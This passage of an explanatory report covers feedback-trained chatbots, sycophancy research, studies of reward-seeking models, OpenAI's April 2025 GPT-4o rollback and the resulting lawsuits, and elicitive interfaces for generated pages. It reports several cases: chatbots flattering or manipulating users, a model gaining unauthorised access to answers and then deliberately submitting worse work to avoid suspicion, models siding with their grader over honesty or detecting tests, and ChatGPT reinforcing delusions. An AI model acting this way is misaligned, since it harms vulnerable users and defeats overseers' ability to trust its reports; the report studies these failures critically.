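An obvious objection is that the researchers designed their simulated users to produce this result. They instructed a model to reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to provide it. The booking system always failed. In the advice setting, users who took the risky step always enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The chatbot was also trained only to earn high ratings, whereas Meta combined its heart reactions with larger rewards for helpfulness and safety.

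The experiments therefore can't show how often real products learn to manipulate people. They show what this kind of training does if some users reward harm, and the researchers argue that a few such users are enough. Users might reward harm because they like to hear that they are right and they vote straight after a conversation, before any harm appears. No user can see everything a chatbot does, so the booking result doesn't depend on a gullible minority.

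Some evidence from real products and people is consistent with these results. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. They suggest a connection but can't prove one. They also cite a study by Wen and others (2024), in which training on human judgments taught models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI released five months after the experiments, and then withdrew, is a similar case involving an ordinary assistant.

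### People who prefer advice that flatters them

Researchers don't need to train a dangerous chatbot to test whether real people reward harmful agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how agreeable existing models are. Eleven models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong.

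In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, the researchers then compared a response that approved of the person's behaviour with one that disapproved. The table shows two of these experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single response. In the other, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of the approving response | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
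|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

The approving responses made participants less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and participants rated them more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one. People often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In the third experiment, participants trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

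These results measure what people intended to do, not what they did. They also compare approval only with disapproval, not with a neutral response, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. When people discussed their own conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some of those people may have been right.

Still, the study suggests that the simulation's 2% was a cautious assumption for mild flattery, because Cheng and colleagues found the effects across personalities, ages and attitudes to AI, not just in a vulnerable few. The study doesn't show that ordinary people would reward encouragement to steal or take drugs, as the simulated users did. It also points to a harm that feedback buttons can't record, because the person who never gets an apology doesn't rate the chatbot.

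### Real conversations and a real reward model

The ratings of Claude conversations described earlier fit this pattern, since people gave more thumbs-up than average when the chatbot risked distorting their beliefs or judgment. *Who's in Charge?* also estimates how common such conversations are, using a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. In about one in 1,300, the chatbot's behaviour had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

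Most of the distortion came from the chatbot agreeing with users, and little from invented facts. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, rarely checking it against reality. They resembled the simulated therapy users more than one might expect. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, by far the most common topic. An average across all conversations would therefore mostly reflect people who wanted help with code.

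The researchers then tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude gives such responses high scores. Anthropic had trained this reward model to score helpful, honest and harmless responses highly. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then took samples of increasing size from these responses and selected the one in each sample that the reward model scored highest. The larger the sample, the more strongly the reward model's scoring affects the result.

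The share of responses that took over the user's judgment changed little. So training with this reward model wouldn't teach the behaviour, as training on simulated thumbs-up did, but it wouldn't remove it either. This is moderately reassuring about training that combines several goals. However, choosing among 32 responses is a much weaker test than many rounds of training, in which a small preference can add up.

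### Whether newer models aim at whatever scores them

The Llama chatbot only had to repeat what had earned good ratings, which required no concept of a rating. More capable models may recognise that they are being scored and try to work out what earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because a model that aims for a high score and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

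The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

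| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions sided with the grader rather than with OpenAI's leadership, and the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Without the belief that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise about as often after reading documents as before. The main effect therefore came from that belief, which nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

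The researchers found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 coding tests, where the grader and another party preferred different styles of code. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. A version that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

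The o3 versions aren't the product that OpenAI released, and an automatic grader, not users, scored them. The results therefore don't establish that chatbots trained on thumbs-up will deliberately aim for thumbs-up. But a model that had learned to follow its grader might do this if users' votes were the grader. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried could also fail on such a model, since a filter or added safety data might teach it only what the grader checks.

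Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of this in newer models. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their work accordingly. Claude Mythos once gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. These individual examples don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

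Just telling a model what the grader rewards and watching what it does is no longer a reliable test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer.

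## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic. Williams and colleagues found a similar failure in simulations, but this one occurred in a product with 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI published a short explanation of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some employees spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

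### From the A/B test to the rollback

The update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' votes. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI assessed it separately.

Engineers produced many versions of the new model and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version that employees called HH was the favourite in an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI confirms that the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and that such tests look at votes, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, but it gives no figures.

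OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. But OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but it is unclear whether OpenAI failed to recognise the problem or overruled people who had named it.

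OpenAI admits that it had to choose between the testers' doubts and the favourable numbers, and that it chose wrongly. A test for sycophancy might have resolved the conflict, but the launch checks didn't include one. The omission was surprising because Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022 and, as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, already ruled out flattering people.

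OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it responded that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, more seriously, the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

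By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night, to limit the damage, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Two things may explain why people in the A/B test liked a model that others hated a few days later. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. People may also enjoy one flattering response but tire of flattery after many. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which supports the second explanation. But the company published no data that would distinguish between the two.

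### How a useful signal can tip the mixture

Votes can be useful in training because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They are less useful for choosing between two acceptable responses when one is more pleasant to read.

Suppose the cook asks ChatGPT whether to leave her job and open a vegan pasta café. A candid reply warns her that the rent may be more than she can earn, and a flattering one praises her courage. The primary reward signal, which here stands for accuracy and helpfulness, gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.6. The thumbs signal, which predicts how users would vote, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. These scores are invented. If *w* is the share of the weight that thumbs carry, then:

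total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The candid reply scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one on the primary signal and 0.4 lower on the thumbs signal, so training favours the flattering reply once thumbs make up more than a third of the total weight. At smaller weights, the thumbs signal reduces the candid reply's lead but doesn't reverse it.

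The same arithmetic shows how several changes can each pass a test alone but fail when combined. Suppose engineers raise the weight on thumbs ratings from 0.2 to 0.3, and better memory makes flattering replies more personal, which raises their primary score from 0.6 to 0.68.

| Change | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| More weight on thumbs | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Better memory | 0.74 | 0.72 |
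| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The candid response wins if only one of the changes is made, but loses if both are. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift. The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH reached the simpler conclusion that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

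OpenAI hasn't said how much weight the votes carried, so outsiders can't check either explanation. But the new signal can't be the only cause of the sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too.

### The version that OpenAI restored

That version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced than the April update. However, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

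OpenAI released GG before it added the new reward signal, so GG's sycophancy must have had another source. User feedback could still have contributed, since OpenAI says it also uses votes more generally to shape how its models behave.

OpenAI had received a warning about this behaviour in March, when Altman and other leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. These people were delighted with the product and would probably have given it a thumbs-up. The emails alarmed OpenAI because they described what the conversations were about, which a thumbs-up rating doesn't record.

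### What the Times's cases can show

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality, and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family.

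These cases are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't establish how often ChatGPT caused harm. The reporters went looking for crises but would have missed many. Dividing the 50 cases by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users gives one in 16 million, which almost certainly underestimates how many users had a crisis. But some of these people might have had a crisis without a chatbot, and there is no comparison group to show how many. Few of the cases can be due to HH alone, because it was available to everybody for only a few days and some people's delusions lasted for months.

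OpenAI had no better count at the time. Its investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of distress. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. Any group that large will include many people with psychosis or mania, whatever software they use, so these figures don't measure harm either. They also describe users of GPT-5 rather than users of the April update.

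Altman concluded that "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because between 5% and 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Most people who are prone to delusions won't develop them by using ChatGPT, but the figure suggests that OpenAI can't identify everyone at risk by looking for people who are already ill.

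### Whether return visits show that a product is useful

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that counting how often people used the chatbot was controversial inside OpenAI when he introduced it in early 2023. Researchers there were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI defends this measure in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return, because it says this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals, since people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe for longer.

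Someone who understands their lab results after five minutes will close the app, and may come back next week with another question. That visit would score poorly on session length, but the return would be counted in its favour if the product measured return visits. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return is better evidence of value than another ten minutes of scrolling.

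But HH is a direct counterexample, because people were more likely to return to it and OpenAI itself still judged it a failure. The two-selves model also assumes that people form no habits and know what a visit is worth to them. A man who believes ChatGPT is helping him with a world-changing formula has good reason to return daily, and would say he finds it useful. The heaviest users in the study that OpenAI and MIT had published in March fared worst on average, which was another reason for caution.

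It seems better to measure whether people finish what they came to do, but OpenAI didn't explain in its statement how it would know. It did say it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

OpenAI also introduced break reminders for long sessions. Its published example pairs a question about whether this is a good time for a break with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button lets users say they regret the time they spent, so if OpenAI counts these clicks as feedback, it will hear only from people who want to continue and people who were apparently satisfied.

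In October, two months after the August statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. Four employees who could see the message said it linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

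OpenAI could reach a target for daily users without making its chatbot flattering, by improving its answers or attracting new people. But HH had appeared to do better on this kind of measure, so a team with such a target would need other checks strong enough to block an update like HH.

### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the significant advances.

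Outside researchers also found improvements. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, concluded that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better, but still had trouble responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses concern people who use ChatGPT heavily.

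OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI (2026) later explained that others needed time to move creative work to GPT-5 or preferred GPT-4o's style.

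These protests are harder to interpret than a thumbs-up. They came from people who had used GPT-4o for months and were paying for it, so they weren't reacting to one pleasant response. A company that ignored them would be deciding that it knew better than its customers what they should like. But people would also be likely to grow attached to a model that constantly agreed with them. The protests alone don't show how many users valued GPT-4o's warmth or its help with writing, and how many valued being told they were right.

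OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The remaining users cared more about the model than that figure suggests. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers, so most free users couldn't have chosen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some of those who could choose it were attached enough to build their own versions before the retirement. Developers could still use the model in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

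### Personality settings and launch checks

In its first post after the rollback, OpenAI argued that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million people, and promised to let users choose from several. By autumn 2025 users could select styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". By January 2026 they could also adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm.

These settings have an advantage over training on votes because the cook can choose "friendly" without changing anyone else's ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't have to infer from her votes that everybody wants more praise. But she probably wants encouragement with her cooking, not false reassurance about the café. A friendly reply can still warn her about the rent, so OpenAI would need to test whether the friendlier settings also make the model more likely to agree. The settings also offer little protection to someone who wants confirmation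 of a delusion, because they can choose the most agreeable style.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks.
- It would give more weight to staff who try out a model by hand, and sometimes let volunteers test it early.
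- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because in April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh a vague objection from a few testers against a favourable A/B test. It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, since a company rarely announces updates it decides not to release.

A sycophancy test that uses single questions can miss a model that becomes more agreeable over a hundred messages. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in the reward-seeking experiments, and could flatter people less in a test than in ordinary use. One remedy is to build tests from real conversations that went badly. OpenAI does this for prohibited content, according to its August 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, using difficult examples that its existing models hadn't handled well. Such tests are designed to produce high error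 rates, so they are better for comparing two models than for estimating how often either one fails.

Sycophancy remained common across the industry in the meantime, as Cheng and colleagues found.

### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In November, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the lawyers claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

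This claim resembles what employees told the Times about HH, but it concerns a different decision. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, nearly a year before the update it withdrew. The table separates what the company has confirmed from what others have said.

| Subject | OpenAI has confirmed | Employees have told the Times | Lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Some testers felt the April update was slightly off | Staff discussed its sycophancy before launch | OpenAI had been warned before it first released GPT-4o |
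| Motive | It launched the update because test users responded well | Test users were more likely to return daily | OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to increase engagement |
| Harm | GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or dependency | Leaders received puzzling emails from users in March 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to suicides and violence |

The information in the third column comes mostly from people the Times doesn't name, although several of them described the same events. No court has yet decided whether the allegations in the last column are true.

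California has coordinated many of the private suits before one San Francisco court. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, describes the suits in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. The proceeding began with 12 cases. The motion to combine them discussed eight, including five wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December 2026 there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The case in that article concerns conversations in March and April 2026, when GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT, so the litigation is no longer only about that model.

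A federal judge has also let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar case in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling was procedural and didn't address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. The April 2025 update only partly supports this argument. OpenAI released a sycophantic model after users responded well to it, but withdrew it within days, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep people hooked by flattering them.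 The states could reply that OpenAI went back to GG and kept it for months.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August 2026 it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

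The San Francisco cases depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product, and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design defect. If the court agrees with them, the weight a company gives users' votes in training could presumably count as a design decision too.

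## Interfaces that an AI generates and that ask users what they want

ChatGPT's personality settings let people choose among styles that OpenAI has already designed. With a generative interface, an AI model builds a page or tool for a single request, with its own layout and controls. Such a page could suit one person better than any fixed design, but the model has to make dozens of choices that the person never mentioned, such as whether to show a budget as a chart or a list. It can guess what the person wants, or it can try to find out by asking, showing alternatives or letting them adjust something, which researchers call elicitation.

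### How a model builds a page for one request

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google built around its Gemini models. The user types a request and gets a complete web page instead of a block of text, often after a minute or two. A request to teach arithmetic to a five-year-old who loves basketball produced "Little Ballers Math Academy", a set of games in which cartoon monsters hold basketballs for the child to count and confetti marks a success.

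The model can use tools to search the web, find photographs and generate images. Its instructions are long (a sample from an early prototype runs to about 3,000 words). Small programs then correct common problems in the finished page.

The sample instructions tell the model to interpret the request, decide on an interactive application, plan its content, search for facts, list about 12 possible features and drop the weak ones before writing the code. None of these steps involves asking the user a question. The model should build an application even when a sentence would do, so someone who asks the time gets a working clock. It must search to confirm facts about people, places and events, and leave out placeholders so that nothing on the page looks unfinished.

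If the cook from the earlier examples asks for a pasta dinner for six, the model might generate a recipe with a timer and a slider for the number of guests. That design would assume that portions matter and price doesn't, and perhaps that all the guests eat cheese.

### How the pages did against text and expert designs

The researchers sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight. They paid freelance web designers $100 to $130 for each site, which usually took three to five hours to make. Raters then compared two formats at a time and could say they had no preference.

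| Format | Elo score | Raters preferred the generated page | Raters preferred this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made site | 1800 | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Generated page | 1736 | – | – |
| Formatted chatbot text | 1438 | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Top search result | 1352 | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain text | 1174 | 97.0% | 3.0% |

Elo is a rating system from chess. As with the reward model's scores, only the difference between two ratings matters:

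expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

With a lead of 64 points, the experts' sites should win about 59% of the comparisons in which raters have a preference. Generated pages lead formatted text by 298 points, so they should win about 85% of such comparisons against it. On a second set of 100 prompts, mostly requests for information, raters preferred the generated page to formatted text 90.5% of the time.

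The choice of model mattered a lot. On the LMArena prompts, 60% of the pages had errors with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and none did with Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3. The long instructions mattered less. With a minimal version of them, the system scored only 57 points lower, so raters would still have preferred its pages in about four out of ten comparisons.

The test did not account for waiting time, because raters saw pages generated in advance. Someone who wants to know whether 897 is prime, one of the test's prompts, may not want to wait a minute for an application.

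Raters also judged pages made for other people's prompts. They could tell whether the basketball page looked attractive and worked, but not whether it suited that child. The result therefore measures appeal more than how well a page meets a person's needs. The comparison with experts has a similar limitation, because the researchers declined to answer the designers' follow-up questions. Designers normally find out what a client wants before building anything, but in this test neither they nor the model could.

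### Learning from choices and from questions

In 2005, long before language models could write web pages, a program called SUPPLE could generate control panels by choosing the arrangement with the lowest estimated burden on the user. It calculated this burden as a weighted sum of more than 40 factors, such as whether a control was a slider or how far an image had to shrink. Its designers had to set the weights by hand, which was slow and produced mistakes.

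*Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) describes a tool that learns the weights from people's choices. It learns from changes a user makes to the page, such as replacing a drop-down menu with a slider. It also shows people two versions and asks which they prefer.

Suppose a teacher controls three classroom lights from a small screen. Shown the controls for one light, he prefers a slider to a menu. But sliders take up more room, so a panel with three of them has to spread its controls over several tabs. Shown both whole panels, he prefers the one with menus and no tabs. The tool turns each answer into an inequality:

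cost of a menu > cost of a slider

3 × cost of a menu < 3 × cost of a slider + cost of tabs

If the penalty weight is 1 for a slider and 2 for a menu, it must be more than 3 for tabs. The tool looks for weights that satisfy as many answers as possible by the widest possible margin, so it can tolerate an occasional careless or contradictory answer. It asks about the whole panel as well as the single control because, in this example, a company that recorded only the teacher's first choice would give him sliders everywhere and tabs he dislikes.

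Either-or questions work only if the designer has already listed the factors. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write its own questions. Some of the 388 participants talked to the model for five minutes, while others described their preferences in a short paragraph or labelled examples. The model then predicted their answers to new cases in three areas: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

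The researchers scored each prediction by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If the model gave "yes" an 80% chance, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three areas, although the sample for the moral questions was too small to be sure.

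One study participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted one ending in ".edu". People often discover what they want only when they see an example. This is a reason to show them examples before relying on their written requests, including the requests they can now write to steer their feeds.

### Changes that people want but don't request

People often don't ask for changes to a page that an AI has generated, even though seeing it gives them something to react to. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Elicitive User Interfaces*. They showed ten people pages that Anthropic's Claude had generated in advance, about credit scores, a scholarship application and a birthday party with a $150 budget, and asked what each person would keep or change.

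The participants named 332 changes. The largest group, 123, concerned how part of a page behaved, for example whether they could enter their own numbers. Another 58 concerned how the part represented information, and 34 concerned whether it should be there. Given the same pie chart of the party budget, one participant wanted to open each slice for more detail, another wanted a plain shopping list, and a third had no use for the chart.

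A polished look discouraged participants from asking for changes. One said that shadows and rounded corners made the page look like a finished product, and that he would have felt free to change plain boxes. Another feared that a vague request would spoil an attractive page. Some couldn't imagine an alternative after seeing one version, and others knew what they wanted but expected the model to redesign everything if they asked.

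Google's ban on placeholders may therefore make users less likely to say that a page doesn't suit them, even though it probably makes pages more appealing to raters.

The figure of 332 needs some caution, because the researchers asked people to look for changes on pages that answered somebody else's request. Wishes that people mention only when asked may not matter much to them. Their reasons for staying silent are more useful than the total, since they suggest what a page could do differently.

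### Six ways in which a question can vary

Kim and colleagues propose that the model generate questions and choices as part of the page, and call the result an elicitive user interface. They describe each question by its position on six axes.

| Axis | What the designer or model decides | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How finished the page looks when it asks | Rough sketch to finished page |
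| Saliency | How noticeable the question is | Quiet mark to interruption |
| Amount | How much it asks at once | One choice to several kinds of choice |
| Frequency | How often it asks, and whether a question returns | Never to several times |
| Assertiveness | How hard it presses for an answer | Hint to a question that blocks progress |
| Placement | How much of the page the question concerns | One value to the whole page |

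A fixed thumbs-down button has the same position on these axes for everyone. Here the model can vary the position for each decision.

In the paper's main example, a researcher's co-authors have left comments in Google Docs, the messaging app Slack, the online editor Overleaf and on a printout she has photographed. She asks for a single page that combines them. An ordinary system might produce a long list that treats a misspelt name and a flaw in the argument as equally important. She might prefer to group the comments by significance, but little in the list would suggest that this is possible.

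The elicitive version first asks the user, in words, which feedback to gather. It then roughly sketches the page as a stacked list and offers other layouts. The user switches to a kanban board, which sorts cards into columns, and tells the system to build it. The finished board has a question mark on one part and a mark for alternatives on another, so she can change those parts without risking changes to the rest.

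The sequence goes from low to high fidelity. Words suit decisions about what to include, a sketch suits the overall layout because it is still easy to change, and small marks suit details that she can judge only on the finished board.

To test the idea, the researchers built a prototype called Ditto. It first generates a page without questions, then lists the decisions the model made, such as the order of items or an assumed weekly budget. It drops any decision that the user specified or that follows a clear convention. For the rest, it chooses positions on the axes and picks from 12 techniques. For example, it might mark the assumed budget with a faint tint and let the user type over the amount. The mark disappears once the user responds.

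An earlier version of Ditto let the model pick techniques from a catalogue, and it sometimes attached a question about the user's circumstances to a choice of layout. The axes reduced these mismatches, but Ditto still depends on the model to identify its own assumptions. It might ask the cook whether $40 is the right budget but not whether her guests eat cheese, which the model has also assumed.

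### What 12 people did with the questions

Twelve students and recent graduates used Ditto for three tasks each, in learning, writing and planning, on topics they chose. The pages showed them 330 marks, and they acted on 139, or 42%. That rate is far above the usual response to feedback buttons, but the participants were paid and had just watched a demonstration of every technique.

Participants said that 63% of the preferences they rated had come to mind only when they saw the mark. They also used marks to limit a change to one part of the page, which addressed the earlier fear that the model would redesign everything. The researchers still found 11 preferences that participants never expressed. One participant thought there should be at most two tabs instead of three but was "too lazy to edit that".

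Participants acted on 50% of the marks that interrupted them and 37% of the less prominent ones. Interrupting may not explain the difference, because Ditto chose which questions to make prominent and may have picked the more important ones. Participants welcomed both kinds of mark about equally. They liked marks that proposed alternatives, but often wanted to remove squiggles that only signalled uncertainty.

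Participants found the marks they hadn't used almost exactly as welcome as the ones they had, rating them 3.97 and 3.98 on a five-point scale. Some had looked at the alternatives and decided that the page was already right. Others got an idea that wasn't among the options. A company that removed every question that got few clicks would therefore lose some that people value.

Kim and colleagues conclude that responses varied more between people than between tasks. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the questions felt, and differences between tasks for 4%. Much of that gap could be due to chance. If the 36 sessions had random scores, grouping them by the 12 people would account for 31% of the variation on average, and grouping them by the three tasks for 6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, as the paper acknowledges.

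There is somewhat better evidence that people differ in how much they like being asked. How receptive someone was in the first two sessions predicted how receptive they were in the third, with a correlation of 0.69, but 12 people are too few for a precise estimate.

### Three people over three days

Three of the participants then used Ditto on their own tasks for six or seven sessions over three to four days. The results included a study guide to the four Gospels, a worst-case projection of the US bond market and a pastry course. After the third session, Ditto began to adjust its questions to a profile of how each person liked to be asked.

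Several parts of each profile stopped changing by the second session. Preferences about fidelity took longer to settle for two of the three participants, whose interest in a rough sketch depended on what it showed. When the researchers revealed the profiles, all three broadly recognised themselves. They preferred adjusting the six axes with sliders to choosing individual techniques, and wanted one profile for all their tasks that they could tune when necessary.

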